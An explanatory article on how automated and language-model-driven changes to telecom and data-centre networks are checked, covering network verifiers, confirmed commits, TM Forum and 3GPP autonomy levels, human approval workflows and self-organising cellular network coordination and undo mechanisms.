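# Self-driving and intent-based networks: how automated changes are checked before they take effect

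## How networks are changed, and what it takes to check a change

A self-driving network is a telecom or data-centre network that software runs with little or no help from people. The software measures the state of the network, detects a problem or receives a goal, works out a change and carries it out. In intent-based networking, a closely related approach, the operator states what the network should achieve and software works out how. The main arguments for both are cost and speed. In *The Self-Driving Network*, Kompella (2017), then a chief technology officer at the router maker Juniper, called operations the biggest cost in networking.

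An engineer who mistypes a command damages one router and usually finds out, but a faulty program can send the same mistake to a thousand routers before anyone notices the first error. Much therefore depends on the gate, the check that a proposed change must pass before it reaches the live network. The proposer is whatever suggests the change, which may be an engineer, an ordinary program, a machine-learning model or a language-model agent (a language model that can also call tools and issue commands).

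### Configuration, control plane and data plane

A network consists of routers joined by links. Routers forward packets, the small units into which computers divide the data they send. Each router has a configuration, a text file that can run to thousands of lines. It lists the addresses of the router's links, the neighbours with which the router exchanges routes, the routing weight of each link and the traffic that the router must refuse. Most changes to a network are edits to these files.

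Routers compute the paths of packets from information they send each other, so the paths do not appear in the configuration. In the simplest design, each router sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the list on, and every router picks the best path it is offered. Engineers call this exchange the control plane. It produces a forwarding table in each router that pairs each block of addresses with the link by which packets for that block must leave. The tables and the hardware that looks up each packet in them make up the data plane.

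A company has a data centre and three other sites, West, North and South. West has no direct link to the data centre, so its traffic passes through North or South. The data centre's servers use the block of addresses that begin with 10.20, written 10.20.0.0/16, and a line in its router's configuration makes the router announce that block. The announcement travels through North and South to West, where the router adds a line to its forwarding table that sends traffic for 10.20.0.0/16 to North. Now an engineer edits the announcement and types 10.200 instead of 10.20. The data centre's router announces a block that no server uses, the routers at North and South delete the old route, and within seconds West's router drops every packet for the data centre. Nobody has changed West's router and no link has failed. There may be no alarm either, because each router has computed a correct table from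 a wrong input.

Problems in real networks are often harder to foresee, because a configuration can work for months until a link fails and the routers compute new paths. Mahajan, in *Network verification*, starts from an outage at the American operator T-Mobile in which at least 41% of attempted calls failed, including at least 23,621 calls to the emergency number 911. In his simplified version of the outage, a network joining four cities gains a fifth site, Denver, with its own links. When one link fails, traffic between the other cities starts to pass through Denver. He writes that it would have helped to check in advance that no traffic could pass through Denver, and to predict the effect of a link failure.

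### The closed loop

An engineer who repairs a network looks at the symptoms, finds the cause, picks a remedy, applies it and looks again. A closed loop is automation that goes through the same round without waiting for a person at each step. Feamster and Rexford (2017), in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, give a case that shows the steps, a congested link between an operator's network and another company's:

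1. Measure. The routers count the traffic on the link and send the counts to a program.
2. Analyse. The program compares the load with a threshold, or estimates from it what users experience, such as video that stalls.
3. Decide. The program chooses how much of the excess to move to a second link.
4. Act. The program changes the routing, and the next measurement shows whether the change helped.

Measuring the network again after a change closes the loop. The survey *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-loop" for automation that runs a fixed procedure without correcting it based on the results. For example, a script that installs new software on every router is open-loop if it goes on to the second router even when the first has not come back online.

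A feedback loop that reacts too fast sends traffic to an empty link, fills it, and sends the traffic back. Feamster and Rexford therefore list how often to measure, how often to reroute and how to limit churn among the questions to settle. *Toward Self-Driving Networks* (Rexford, 2018) describes loops that run inside the data plane, for instance to steer traffic to the best-performing path or to slow the heaviest flows. A person can check the rules for such loops beforehand, but the loops leave no time to check each action.

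The ambition to build computer systems that manage themselves dates from 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, borrowed the term "autonomic" from the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature. IBM's *autonomic computing* manifesto of that year named complexity as the industry's main obstacle and warned of a shortage of people to keep its systems running. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a control loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. They expected trust to grow in stages, with the software first collecting information, then advising, and only later acting on lower-level decisions. Also in 2003, David Clark and colleagues proposed the Knowledge Plane, a layer of software agents that would share what they knew about the state of the Internet across company boundaries to find out, for example, why a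 user cannot load a web page. Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026), in *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, argue that the technology of the day lacked the reasoning and free-form communication the plan needed. They argue that language models now supply both, but still think it is too early to deploy the result. Kompella presented the comparison with self-driving cars in March 2016, and in 2017 he suggested a test, which was to run a data centre for six months with no human intervention. Feamster and Rexford's paper of that year set out a research programme for self-driving networks that would learn from data instead of using hand-made models of each protocol.

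### Intents, policies and invariants

A loop needs a goal, and people can state one in more or less detail. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, a document of the Internet Research Task Force, define an intent as a set of goals and outcomes stated without the means of achieving them, and a policy as a set of rules that governs a system's choices. A configuration is more specific again. Here is one goal in each form:

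- Intent: "Only the finance staff can reach the payroll records."
- Policy: "Deny traffic to the payroll servers unless it comes from the finance department's addresses."
- Configuration: "On interface 3 of the data centre's router, permit packets from 10.30.4.0/24 to 10.20.7.0/24 and drop all other packets for 10.20.7.0/24."

Clemm and colleagues use a rule like the policy above as an example of what an intent is not. Each step down the list adds details that the previous line left open, and those details can be wrong. For example, a payroll clerk who works from home belongs to the finance staff, but her packets do not come from 10.30.4.0/24, so the configuration blocks her even though the intent is to give her access. Standards bodies have defined an intent lifecycle partly to catch such errors.

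An invariant is a property that must hold before, during and after every change. Network engineers mostly care about four. Reachability means that packets can get from one place to another, such as from every site to the data centre. Isolation means that certain packets can never reach a given destination. Freedom from loops means that no packet returns to a router it has already left. Looping packets use up link capacity. Spare capacity means that no link carries more than a set share of its capacity, which leaves room for a surge or for traffic rerouted from a failed link.

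These are less simple than they sound. Mahajan points out that "hosts A can reach hosts B" is ambiguous, since an application needs to reach any one of several name servers, whereas the front end of a service may need to reach all of its back-end addresses. Packets can also loop during a change even when neither the old tables nor the new ones contain a loop. Suppose that South's own link to the data centre is under repair, so South sends its packets through West. When the link returns, the operator wants West to send its packets through South. If West's router switches first, West sends to South while South still sends to West, and the packets circle until South's table changes.

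### What a network verifier computes

A network verifier is a program that computes, from configurations or forwarding tables, whether a property holds for every packet in the modelled cases. Test packets cannot establish this because there are too many possible headers. The fields that routers commonly consult (two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number) make up 104 bits in the older and still common version of the Internet protocol, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. The verifier instead works on sets of packets, which is possible because a forwarding table treats all the addresses in a block alike. It can start with all the packets that might enter at West and split them into subsets according to the lines of West's table. It then moves each subset to the next router and splits it again, until every subset has arrived, met a filter or come back to a router it has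 already passed. If a subset ends in the wrong place, the invariant fails, and any packet in that subset is a counterexample. Batfish, the open-source verifier that Mahajan describes, reads the configurations, simulates the control plane to obtain the tables that the routers would compute, and checks those tables, so an engineer can test an edit before any router receives it. For the mistyped 10.200, it would report a packet from West to a 10.20 address that West's router drops.

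A verifier's answer is exact for its model of the network but doesn't cover anything outside that model. According to Mahajan, verification covers configuration and state but assumes that the routers' hardware and software work correctly, so a bug in a router's operating system can bring down a network whose configuration passed. The model may also be wrong about what a command does, because manufacturers leave some behaviour undocumented. To catch such errors, Batfish's developers added a stage that compares its results with an emulator's. The usual reachability check doesn't account for load, so it finds a path for a packet even if the link is so full that the router discards every third one. Radio conditions are even harder to check, because the signal between a mast and a phone varies with buildings and the user's movements, which no configuration file records. Finally, someone has to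 write the invariants, and the verifier can't find a fault in behaviour that none of them covers. Mahajan's partial remedy is to check the change rather than the whole network, since an engineer who cannot specify everything can usually state what an edit should do, such as leave reachability unchanged.

### Safeguards on the live network

Operators cover some of these gaps with safeguards that work while the change takes effect. In a staged rollout, they apply the change to a few devices, watch those for a time, and then extend it to the rest. This can expose software bugs and overload that a verifier does not cover, if the problems appear on those few devices during the watching period. A staged rollout misses faults that appear only once every router has the new version.

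The self-reverting commit guards against a different accident, in which an engineer commits a configuration change (puts it into force) that cuts her own connection to the router, so she cannot send the command to undo it. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011), the standard for changing device configurations remotely, provides a "confirmed commit" for this case. Under the clause, reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), the device must return to its earlier configuration unless a second, confirming command arrives in time. The IETF's *Errata Held for Document Update* notice on the same standard quotes two more triggers, a reboot and a session that ends early (unless the engineer asked for the change to survive that). Nokia's router manual gives a default wait of 600 seconds. This rollback restores the configuration, but not the calls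 dropped during the wait. When a program sends the confirmation, the protection depends on the test the program runs first, so a script that confirms immediately removes it.

Human approval requires a person to accept a proposed change before it is made. That person may know something that no invariant covers, such as that a big match is on tonight and the stadium's links should stay as they are. But nobody can trace 10³¹ headers through a thousand routers by eye or keep pace with a loop that acts every second, so the industry's autonomy levels, which run from 0 to 5, differ largely in which decisions remain with people. Zhang and colleagues favour letting language models draft changes, while controllers, verifiers and authorisation procedures govern whether and how those changes take effect.

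Some AI safety researchers want a similar separation for AI in general, which they call guaranteed-safe AI. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check an output against the specification and reports how strong the assurance is, on a graded scale that some people have criticized. The nearest equivalents in a network are the model of the routers, the invariants and the network verifier. Networks have an advantage over most of the world because their operators hold a written configuration for nearly everything in them.

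### A gate at work on a small network

The four-site company illustrates how a gate treats a learned proposer. West sends 40 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of traffic towards the data centre, North sends 35 and South sends 15. At first, all of West's traffic goes through North. The link from South to the data centre has a capacity of 50 Gb/s, and the other three links have 100 Gb/s each. The gate enforces a single invariant, that no link may carry more than 80% of its capacity.

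The optimiser is a machine-learning model that proposes routing changes to reduce the load on the busiest link, which is now the one from North to the data centre, at 75% full. Its training data come from a year when the North and South links both had a capacity of 100, but the operator has since halved the South link's capacity. The model makes two proposals. Proposal A moves three quarters of West's traffic to the southern route, and the model forecasts a load of 45% on each link into the data centre. Proposal B moves one quarter, and the model forecasts a load of 65% on the busier link.

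The gate takes the capacities from the current configuration and the traffic from the latest measurement, and does not use the forecasts. It computes each link's load with a formula that Feamster and Rexford set out: u(l) = Σ r(i,j,l) × v(i,j). Here v(i,j) is the traffic from entry point i to exit point j, r(i,j,l) is the fraction of it that crosses link l, and the sum is over all pairs. Under proposal A, the link from South to the data centre carries 0.75 × 40 = 30 from West and all 15 from South, a total of 45.

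| Link | Capacity | Load now | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West to North | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| North to data centre | 100 | 75 (75%) | 45 (45%) | 65 (65%) |
| West to South | 100 | 0 (0%) | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) |
| South to data centre | 50 | 15 (30%) | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |
| Gate's decision | | | reject | accept |

The gate doesn't need access to the model's internals, and a wrong assumption in the model does no harm unless the gate relies on it too. If the gate had taken its capacity figures from the same outdated records, it would have approved A.

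The gate can also accept a change that turns out badly. Suppose that an hour after B takes effect, South's own traffic rises from 15 to 45. The South link then has to carry 55, which exceeds its capacity of 50, so it drops packets. Without B it would have carried 45, which is nearly full but within capacity. The gate's calculation was correct for the traffic it had measured. The operator could have the gate test every proposal against the highest traffic of the past month. If South had reached 35 in that month, B would have put 45 on the link and failed the test. But that gate would also refuse B on ordinary days, when B is an improvement. No proposal from the optimiser could meet an even stricter invariant, that the network must survive the loss of any one link, because without the link from North to the data centre, 90 gigabits per second would have to cross a link built for 50.

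## Autonomy levels and where human approval sits

The autonomy levels from 0 to 5 come from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, which started a project on autonomous networks in 2019. TM Forum divides the work of running a network into five kinds of task. Four are the steps of the closed loop: awareness (watching the network), analysis, decision and execution (carrying out the change). The fifth, handling intent, means turning a goal into instructions for the other four and then judging whether the network met the goal. The table below follows the one in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). It uses "both" where people and the system do the work together.

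| Level | Carrying out changes | Watching the network | Analysing | Deciding | Handling intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 High | System | System | System | System | Both |
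| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply to selected scenarios, and only Level 5 covers all of them. A scenario is one type of work in one part of the network, such as repairing faults in the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and controllers that connect phones to the operator's core network. An operator can therefore be at Level 4 for one job and at Level 2 for another.

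3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, has a table that matches TM Forum's in every cell and differs only in the names of some levels. It appears in specification TS 28.100, which the European standards body ETSI published as *Levels of autonomous network* (2024). Where people and the system share a task, the division of labour depends on the scenario, and the specification leaves it open. According to a note under the table, a decision reviewed by a person overrides a conflicting one generated by the system at every level.

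### From Level 3 to Level 4

Between Level 3 and Level 4, analysis and decision pass entirely to the system, and people start to share the handling of intent with it. The practical difference is who writes the rules. At Level 3 the system makes some of the decisions by following rules or policies that people have written, which 3GPP calls control information. One such rule might be "if a cell stops carrying traffic, restart it once, then call an engineer". At Level 4 a person states the goal and the system derives the rules from it, although people still write the instructions for that translation. TM Forum describes the same step as AI generating the rules, with people assisting systems rather than the other way round.

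What a person approves depends on the autonomy level. At Level 2 a person makes every decision, so no change goes ahead without human approval. Level 3 allows an operator either to have an engineer approve each repair or to have her approve a rule once and let the system apply it from then on. At Level 4 the engineer approves goals and limits and handles exceptions. TM Forum's target for Level 4 fault management automates everything except on-site work and "high-risk command review", and it also requires manual review for certain remote repairs. The target doesn't list which commands count as high-risk, so one operator could require dozens of approvals and another almost none.

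TM Forum also concedes that Level 4 can't cover every scenario, because the system may be unable to resolve a conflict between the goals of two closed loops. A Level 5 system would have to resolve such conflicts itself, for example between customer experience and carbon footprint. TM Forum expects that some operators will never move to Level 5.

*Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from ETSI's group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM), explains why it matters that the system writes its own rules. It defines no autonomy levels of its own and refers to TM Forum's. The study distinguishes automation, whose results are predictable within the conditions its designers foresaw, from autonomy, which adapts to new conditions and is less predictable. In its example, a customer complains that video stutters. If measurements show a fault on a particular path, an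 ordinary closed loop can apply a remedy that its designers prepared. If every measurement looks normal, that loop has no prepared remedy to apply, so a second, "proactive" loop reasons about possible causes and redesigns the first one.

Changes are harder to check before they take effect when the control loop can rewrite its own rules. A review of the rules before the loop is switched on is useful only while the rules and conditions stay the same. If the loop rewrites its rules, a person or an automated check has to review either the new rules or each action that follows from them.

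### A failing cell site at three levels

Suppose an operator installs new software in the evening on a base station that serves three cells. At two in the morning, one cell stops carrying calls, and the site and its neighbours raise forty alarms. 3GPP divides the management of such faults into eleven tasks, from collecting alarms to carrying out the repair, and assigns them differently at each autonomy level.

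At Level 2 the system collects the alarms, filters out redundant ones using rules that people have set, recognises that a cell has failed and identifies the affected equipment. The engineer on duty looks for the root cause, notices the new software, compares a restart with a return to the previous version and chooses the previous version. The system then carries out her command. If she is busy with another fault, the cell stays down until she gets to this one.

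At Level 3 the system also looks for the root cause, following a procedure that people wrote. For certain faults, it then works out possible repairs and chooses one. If the operator has a rule to restore the old version when a site fails within a day of an update, the site may be working again before anyone reads the alarm. Without such a rule, the engineer receives a diagnosis and decides what to do. People still translate the operator's goals into rules and judge whether the repairs meet those goals.

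At Level 4 the operator might state only the goal "restore a failed cell within fifteen minutes". The system generates the rules for filtering, diagnosis and repair, decides without a person, and reports whether it met the target. Under TM Forum's exception, an engineer still has to review a software change on a live site if the operator treats it as a high-risk command, and at two in the morning that review could easily use up the fifteen minutes.

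The levels don't always cover repairs that need someone on site, such as when a power supply burns out and there is no backup. ETSI's text of the 3GPP specification leaves this physical work out of the classification. TM Forum includes it in its Level 4 target, under which a technician, helped by a software assistant, should fix the fault in a single visit.

Now suppose the diagnosis is wrong, and the real cause is a damaged cable between the base station and one antenna. Going back to the old software would interrupt the two healthy cells for several minutes and repair nothing. The engineer at Level 2 could make this mistake too. But 3GPP's list treats evaluating the possible repairs and choosing one as a single task, which the system performs at Level 4. The list has no separate step in which a person or a second program checks the choice before it takes effect.

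### An approval workflow for a language-model agent

A more detailed account of human approval comes from Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*. This is a draft for discussion in the Internet Research Task Force's network management group, and it has no force as a standard. Its authors want a person to review what a language-model agent proposes before the change reaches the network. The process goes roughly as follows:

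1. An engineer or an automatic trigger creates an agent for one task, such as rerouting traffic, and gives it its own identity and permissions.
2. The agent submits a configuration, a confidence score (for example from 0 to 100) and a rationale that names the main factors behind the proposal. The system can add a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts.
3. Software checks the configuration against the device's data model, which lists the settings that the device accepts. It also checks the agent's permissions, which might let the agent read and update settings but not delete them. If either check fails, the agent receives the errors and can try again.
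4. An engineer checks the proposal against the operator's goals, the regulations and security requirements. She approves, rejects, modifies or defers it.
5. The system records the input data, the choice of model, the time, the agent's identity, the engineer's decision, the command finally executed and a risk level.

The automatic checks in step 3 cover only the data model and the agent's permissions. The engineer's slip in the four-site company, 10.200 in place of 10.20, would pass both, because 10.200.0.0/16 is a valid address block and an agent assigned to edit route announcements has permission to edit them. Batfish would catch the slip, and Cui and colleagues mention it as a tool the agent may call. They also list simulating the configuration among the remedies for proposals that are well-formed but wrong. However, they require only the step 3 checks before the engineer's review.

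The engineer therefore carries much of the burden. Cui and colleagues want her to consider a change's side effects and local knowledge such as planned maintenance. If an agent proposes a filter to stop an attack that floods the network with traffic, for instance, she can judge which legitimate customers it would also block. They insist that a human give final approval for high-impact changes. They also list automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, as an unsolved problem, and ask how to keep the review from becoming a "procedural confirmation". The confidence score may not help much with this, because it comes from the same module as the proposal. They, too, call such scores insufficient on their own.

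The draft's description of the log is also unfinished. The text requires a risk level in every audit record, but the data model in the appendix has no field for the risk level or the results of the checks. The data model also omits "defer" from the engineer's options. The draft describes good records as necessary for rollback but gives no rollback procedure, so an engineer who approved a bad change would have to undo it with other tools, such as the confirmed commit.

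An operator that sent every change through this workflow could be at Level 3 for that job in TM Forum's table, but not at Level 4, where the system decides alone.

### How operators score a level

An operator scores one scenario at a time, using a questionnaire that covers the five kinds of task. Each question has a weight and up to four graded answers. One sample question from TM Forum, worth 5%, is whether the system automatically collects data when there is a fault in the radio network, such as a failed cell. From best to worst, the answers are that the system collects the data automatically, that it does so using rules or templates people define, that people select the data and the system collects it, and that people use the system to collect the data themselves.

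In the second phase of a pilot in 2024, the average autonomy score for fault management was 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core network, while a separate assessment of the core network's stability averaged 3.5. According to Vangjeli (2025), in *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics to reach AN Level 4*, the questionnaires covered 17 scenarios by November 2025, and fault management in networks that carry Internet traffic averaged 2.4. A score of 2.8 doesn't show which tasks the system performs, because an operator with excellent data collection and manual decisions might score the same as one with poor data collection and automated decisions.

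Operators usually fill in the questionnaire themselves. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes the tool as self-assessment and says 45 operators have used it since 2024. TM Forum's blueprint warns that the levels in its own survey of operators are self-reported, usually refer to the whole network and don't allow a true comparison. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, predicted that without external review every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025. He also wanted assessments to consider whether customers' experience had improved.

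TM Forum has since introduced a validation service, which Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* describes as independent. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reports that TM Forum awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks at one event in Asia. Outside validation should reduce flattering answers, but a certificate covers only the scenario it was awarded for. According to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*, the first Level 4 certificate went to a system that saves energy in a Danish operator's radio network. The system cut the energy needed to send a gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network it covered. The certificate does not cover how the same operator repairs faults or changes its routing.

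### Who acts and who checks

A level records who performs each task, not whether anyone checked the result. For example, two operators might use the same repair software. The first lets it decide and act alone. The second runs every proposed repair through a network verifier and then asks an engineer to approve it. TM Forum's table puts the first operator at Level 4 and the second at Level 3, although the second has more protection against a bad repair. If the second operator dropped the engineer's approval but kept the verifier, it would rise to Level 4, and it would stay there if it then dropped the verifier too.

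3GPP's task list for installing a new base station is a partial exception. It includes a commissioning test, which checks that the software and configuration are correct, and a trial call between two subscribers. People run both tests at Level 2, the system can run them to people's specifications at Level 3, and it runs them alone at Level 4. The tests are therefore part of the workflow, but the level depends on who runs them, not on how many faults they can find. TM Forum's fault-management process is another partial exception. It includes verification in the same phase as the repair, so it can show whether the repair worked but can't prevent the interruption that a wrong repair causes.

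TM Forum also measures results separately from levels. One of its formulas estimates the major faults caused by changes as (1 − s) × n, where s is the share of major changes that succeed at the first attempt and n is the number of major changes. An operator that makes 1,000 such changes a year with a 99% success rate should expect ten major faults. If automation lets it make 5,000 changes, the same rate gives fifty faults, and it needs a 99.8% rate to get back to ten. An operator could detect a poor gate from this number but not from the level, though only after the faults have happened. Participants at a workshop that Vangjeli describes agreed that people will need evidence from real deployments, such as repair times and service availability, before they trust Level 4.

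3GPP introduced the levels to describe autonomy and improve efficiency, not to measure safety. Its rule that a human-reviewed decision prevails gives some protection, but it doesn't require anyone to review decisions.

ETSI's 2026 report on autonomy recommends safety policies that limit what an agent may do, such as a maximum cost each time it adds capacity to a service, together with monitoring for unusual decisions and an emergency stop. It also recommends that the system be able to explain and trace the basis of its decisions. Software can enforce a cost limit before the agent acts, whereas an emergency stop works only once something has visibly gone wrong. The report is a non-binding study and doesn't tie these recommendations to any autonomy level, so an operator can meet every cell of the Level 4 row without an emergency stop.

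## Self-organising cellular networks

Mobile operators ran closed loops on live networks years before TM Forum began to grade them. 3GPP introduced the self-organising network (SON) in Release 8, the edition of its standards that defined 4G, also called LTE. 3GPP's *Telecommunication Management; Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008) appeared in December of that year. A self-organising function is a closed loop that does one job by changing the settings of base stations. Four functions are common:

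- Neighbour-list building: a base station can hand a phone over only to cells on its list of neighbours. When a phone reports a cell that is missing from the list, the base station has the phone read that cell's identity and adds it.
- Load balancing: the function moves phones from a full cell to an emptier one that covers the same place.
- Handover optimisation: the function adjusts the point at which moving phones change cells, so that calls don't drop on the way and phones don't bounce between two cells.
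- Energy saving: the function switches off cells that nobody needs at night or at weekends and has the neighbouring cells cover the gap.

Release 8 concentrated on setting up new base stations, including their neighbour lists, according to 3G4G's *SON in 3GPP Release-8*. 3GPP also has self-healing functions, which limit the damage when equipment fails. In a 2008 white paper, Nomor gave the example of a base station that automatically returns to its previous software version, the repair the engineer chose for the failing cell site at Level 2.

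3GPP specifies the measurements these functions receive, but not how the functions use them. Korhonen of 3GPP, writing in an overview about fifteen years after Release 8, stresses that manufacturers design the algorithms. Functions inside base stations usually come from the stations' manufacturer, while centrally run functions often come from a third party. An operator can therefore have functions from different companies working on the same cells.

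### Two functions and one setting

A phone measures the signals of its own cell and the neighbouring cells in dBm, a logarithmic scale of power. A less negative number means a stronger signal, and a difference of 3 decibels (dB) is a factor of two. In simplified form, the phone moves to a neighbour when

signal of neighbour + offset > signal of serving cell + margin

The margin stops phones from switching cells over tiny differences in signal. The offset is a correction that each cell holds for each neighbour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) describes this offset as the main setting that handover optimisation changes.

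Korhonen describes a cell, A, that fills up at lunchtime because it covers a group of restaurants, while a neighbouring cell, B, also reaches them but has no traffic. Suppose the margin is 3 dB, all offsets are 0, and a diner's phone on A measures A at −95 dBm and B at −94 dBm. The phone stays on A because −94 is less than −95 + 3 = −92.

The load balancer measures a load of 95% on A and raises A's offset for B to +4 dB. Now −94 + 4 = −90, which exceeds −92, so the phone moves to B and frees capacity on A. The load balancer also lowers B's offset for A to −4 dB to keep such phones from returning to A.

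After lunch the diner walks towards A's mast until her phone measures A at −88 dBm and B at −95 dBm. The phone should return to A, but it stays on B because −88 − 4 = −92 does not exceed −95 + 3 = −92. If the two cells share a frequency, A's signal now interferes with B's and is 7 dB stronger. One simulator researchers have used for such studies cuts the connection when the signal is 6 dB weaker than interference and noise, and by that rule her call has already dropped. With offsets of 0, the phone would have returned to A once A was more than 3 dB stronger. Real handovers fail in a similar way. *Self-Organizing Mobility Robustness Optimization in LTE Networks with eICIC* (2013) reports that most failures among phones in vehicles occur because the phone can't decode the message that allows it to send its measurements.

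Handover optimisation counts the dropped calls and sets the offsets back to 0. Suppose that it acts when more than 1% of handovers fail, and that the load balancer acts when a cell is more than 80% full. With invented but plausible figures, lunchtime then looks like this:

| Time | A's offset for B | Load on A | Failed handovers | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 dB | 95% | 0.5% | Load balancer raises the offset |
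| 12:15 | +4 dB | 75% | 3% | Handover optimisation resets it |
| 12:30 | 0 dB | 95% | 0.5% | Load balancer raises the offset |
| 12:45 | +4 dB | 75% | 3% | Handover optimisation resets it |

Both functions work correctly, but they undo each other's changes because the load balancer doesn't measure failed handovers and handover optimisation doesn't measure load. An offset of 2 dB could be a compromise, because phones would return to A once it was more than 5 dB stronger, just before the connection fails. If A is still 85% full at that setting, though, the load balancer will raise the offset again, and somebody has to decide which goal takes priority.

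Researchers recognised early that self-organising functions can interfere with each other. *Load balancing in downlink LTE self-optimizing networks* describes a load balancer that changes handover parameters according to a cell's load. Jansen, Balan and colleagues also adapt handover parameters in *Weighted performance based handover parameter optimization in LTE*, but to improve the handovers themselves. Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues then ran both kinds of function at the same time in a simulated network in *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*. Bandh (2013) warned more generally in *Coordination of autonomic function execution in Self-Organizing Networks* that functions acting simultaneously can end in a loop of oscillating reconfigurations.

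### Coordination before a change

The simplest remedy is to give handover optimisation priority when both functions request a change to the same offset. This doesn't stop the oscillation in the table, because the two requests never arrive together. At noon only the load balancer requests a change, and at 12:15 only handover optimisation does.

The operator can add a lock, which stops other functions from changing a setting for a set time. If handover optimisation resets the offset at 12:15 and locks it until the evening, the oscillation ends and calls no longer drop, but cell A stays crowded through lunch. A lock without a priority would only slow the oscillation. A change keeps affecting the measurements for some time after it takes effect, so a lock that is too short lets another function react to incomplete results. One that is too long blocks changes the network needs. *Impact-time concept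 for SON-Function coordination* (Bandh and Schmelz, 2012) deals with this timing.

A coordinator is a program that applies such rules to every request. It decides whether to accept a request using a description of each function, including the settings that the function changes and the cells that its changes affect. The rules mainly cover conflicts in which two functions change the same setting in the same area, or one function's change distorts the measurements that another relies on. For example, when energy saving switches off a cell, the load on neighbouring cells jumps, and a load balancer might react.

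The European research project SOCRATES, whose final report dates from 2010, split coordination into two stages. Designers would first adjust the functions to each other, and a run-time component would then judge the remaining requests against the operator's objectives. The design stage gets harder as the number of functions grows, since four functions form six pairs and ten form 45.

A later European project, SEMAFOUR, brought together manufacturers, operators and research institutes. Its report on coordination, *Integrated SON Management Requirements and Basic Concepts* (Ben Jemaa, Frenzel and colleagues, 2013), describes functions that come from different manufacturers, rest on different assumptions and run without coordination. The project put three components around its coordinator. The first translates the operator's goals into rules for each function and location, so that handover quality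 could take priority along a motorway and load around a stadium. The second monitors the network and diagnoses problems. The third advises people on problems that the functions can't solve.

A coordinator can block changes before they take effect, but it catches only some problems. Tsvetkov, Sanneck and Carle (2015), in *A graph coloring approach for scheduling undo actions in self-organizing networks*, point out that its rules typically cover only known conflicts and that it doesn't observe how approved changes affect the network. For example, a function using an outdated map could tilt an antenna directly at a new building, and no conflict rule would stop it.

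Some settings can be checked exactly in advance. Each cell has an identifier that phones use to tell it from others, and neighbouring cells must not share one. *Towards Automated Verification of Autonomous Networks* applies model checking, an exhaustive search through the states that a modelled system can reach, to the algorithms that assign these identifiers, and finds potential clashes at the design stage. This works because a clash depends only on the identifiers and on which cells are neighbours. Whether an offset of 4 dB will cause dropped calls depends on radio conditions, so nobody can check it in advance the way Statesman, a later case, checks invariants in a data-centre network.

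### Checking after the change

Tsvetko Tsvetkov, Georg Carle, Henning Sanneck and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and Nokia, therefore worked on a check that comes after the change. It is statistical. It compares a cell's performance with that cell's past performance and undoes changes that seem to have made things worse. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016), set out three steps:

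1. Draw a verification area around each changed cell, usually the cell and its direct neighbours.
2. Watch the area's performance for a time and look for anomalies.
3. For each area that has degraded, issue an undo request, which would return the changed cell to an earlier stable configuration.

They measure an anomaly with a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The standard deviation measures how much the values usually vary. In their example, a cell completed 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.1%, 99.7%, 99.8% and 99.6% of its handovers while the network was healthy, and now completes 90.2%. The average of all seven values is 98.3% and the standard deviation is 3.6 percentage points. The z-score of the latest value is therefore (90.2 − 98.3) / 3.6, or −2.26 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

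That number shows how unusual the drop is but is a poor guide to how bad it is. The calculation includes the new value in the average and the standard deviation, so a large drop increases the standard deviation used to score it. With seven values, the score can't fall below −2.27 even if every handover fails, while a drop to 98.7%, which few customers would notice, scores −1.81. More healthy data allows lower scores. With the seventy rounds of training data in Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's simulations, a total failure could score about −8.3.

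Choosing how long to watch a change is harder. Optimising functions often pass through worse settings on the way to better ones. For instance, a function that adjusts antenna tilt tries an angle, measures the result and corrects it. If the verification process reacts to every dip in performance, it undoes the first step and the function never reaches the better setting. If it waits too long, further changes take effect and nobody can tell which one caused the problem, while customers get poor service.

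Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's answer is to smooth the score. For each cell they average the z-scores of three indicators: handover success, signal quality and the rate at which phones bounce between cells. They combine this average, χ, with the cell's previous state τ:

τ(now) = α × χ(now) + (1 − α) × τ(before)

The weight α is 0.2 if the cell is within one standard deviation of normal, 0.4 between one and two, and 0.8 beyond two. The undo process examines an area only when the average state of its cells falls below −1.75. If a cell starts at 0 and scores −2.1 in one round, its state falls to 0.8 × −2.1 = −1.68, just above the threshold. If it recovers to −0.5 in the next round, the state rises to −1.44 and the optimising function can continue. If it scores −2.1 again, the state drops to −2.02 and can help trigger the undo process.

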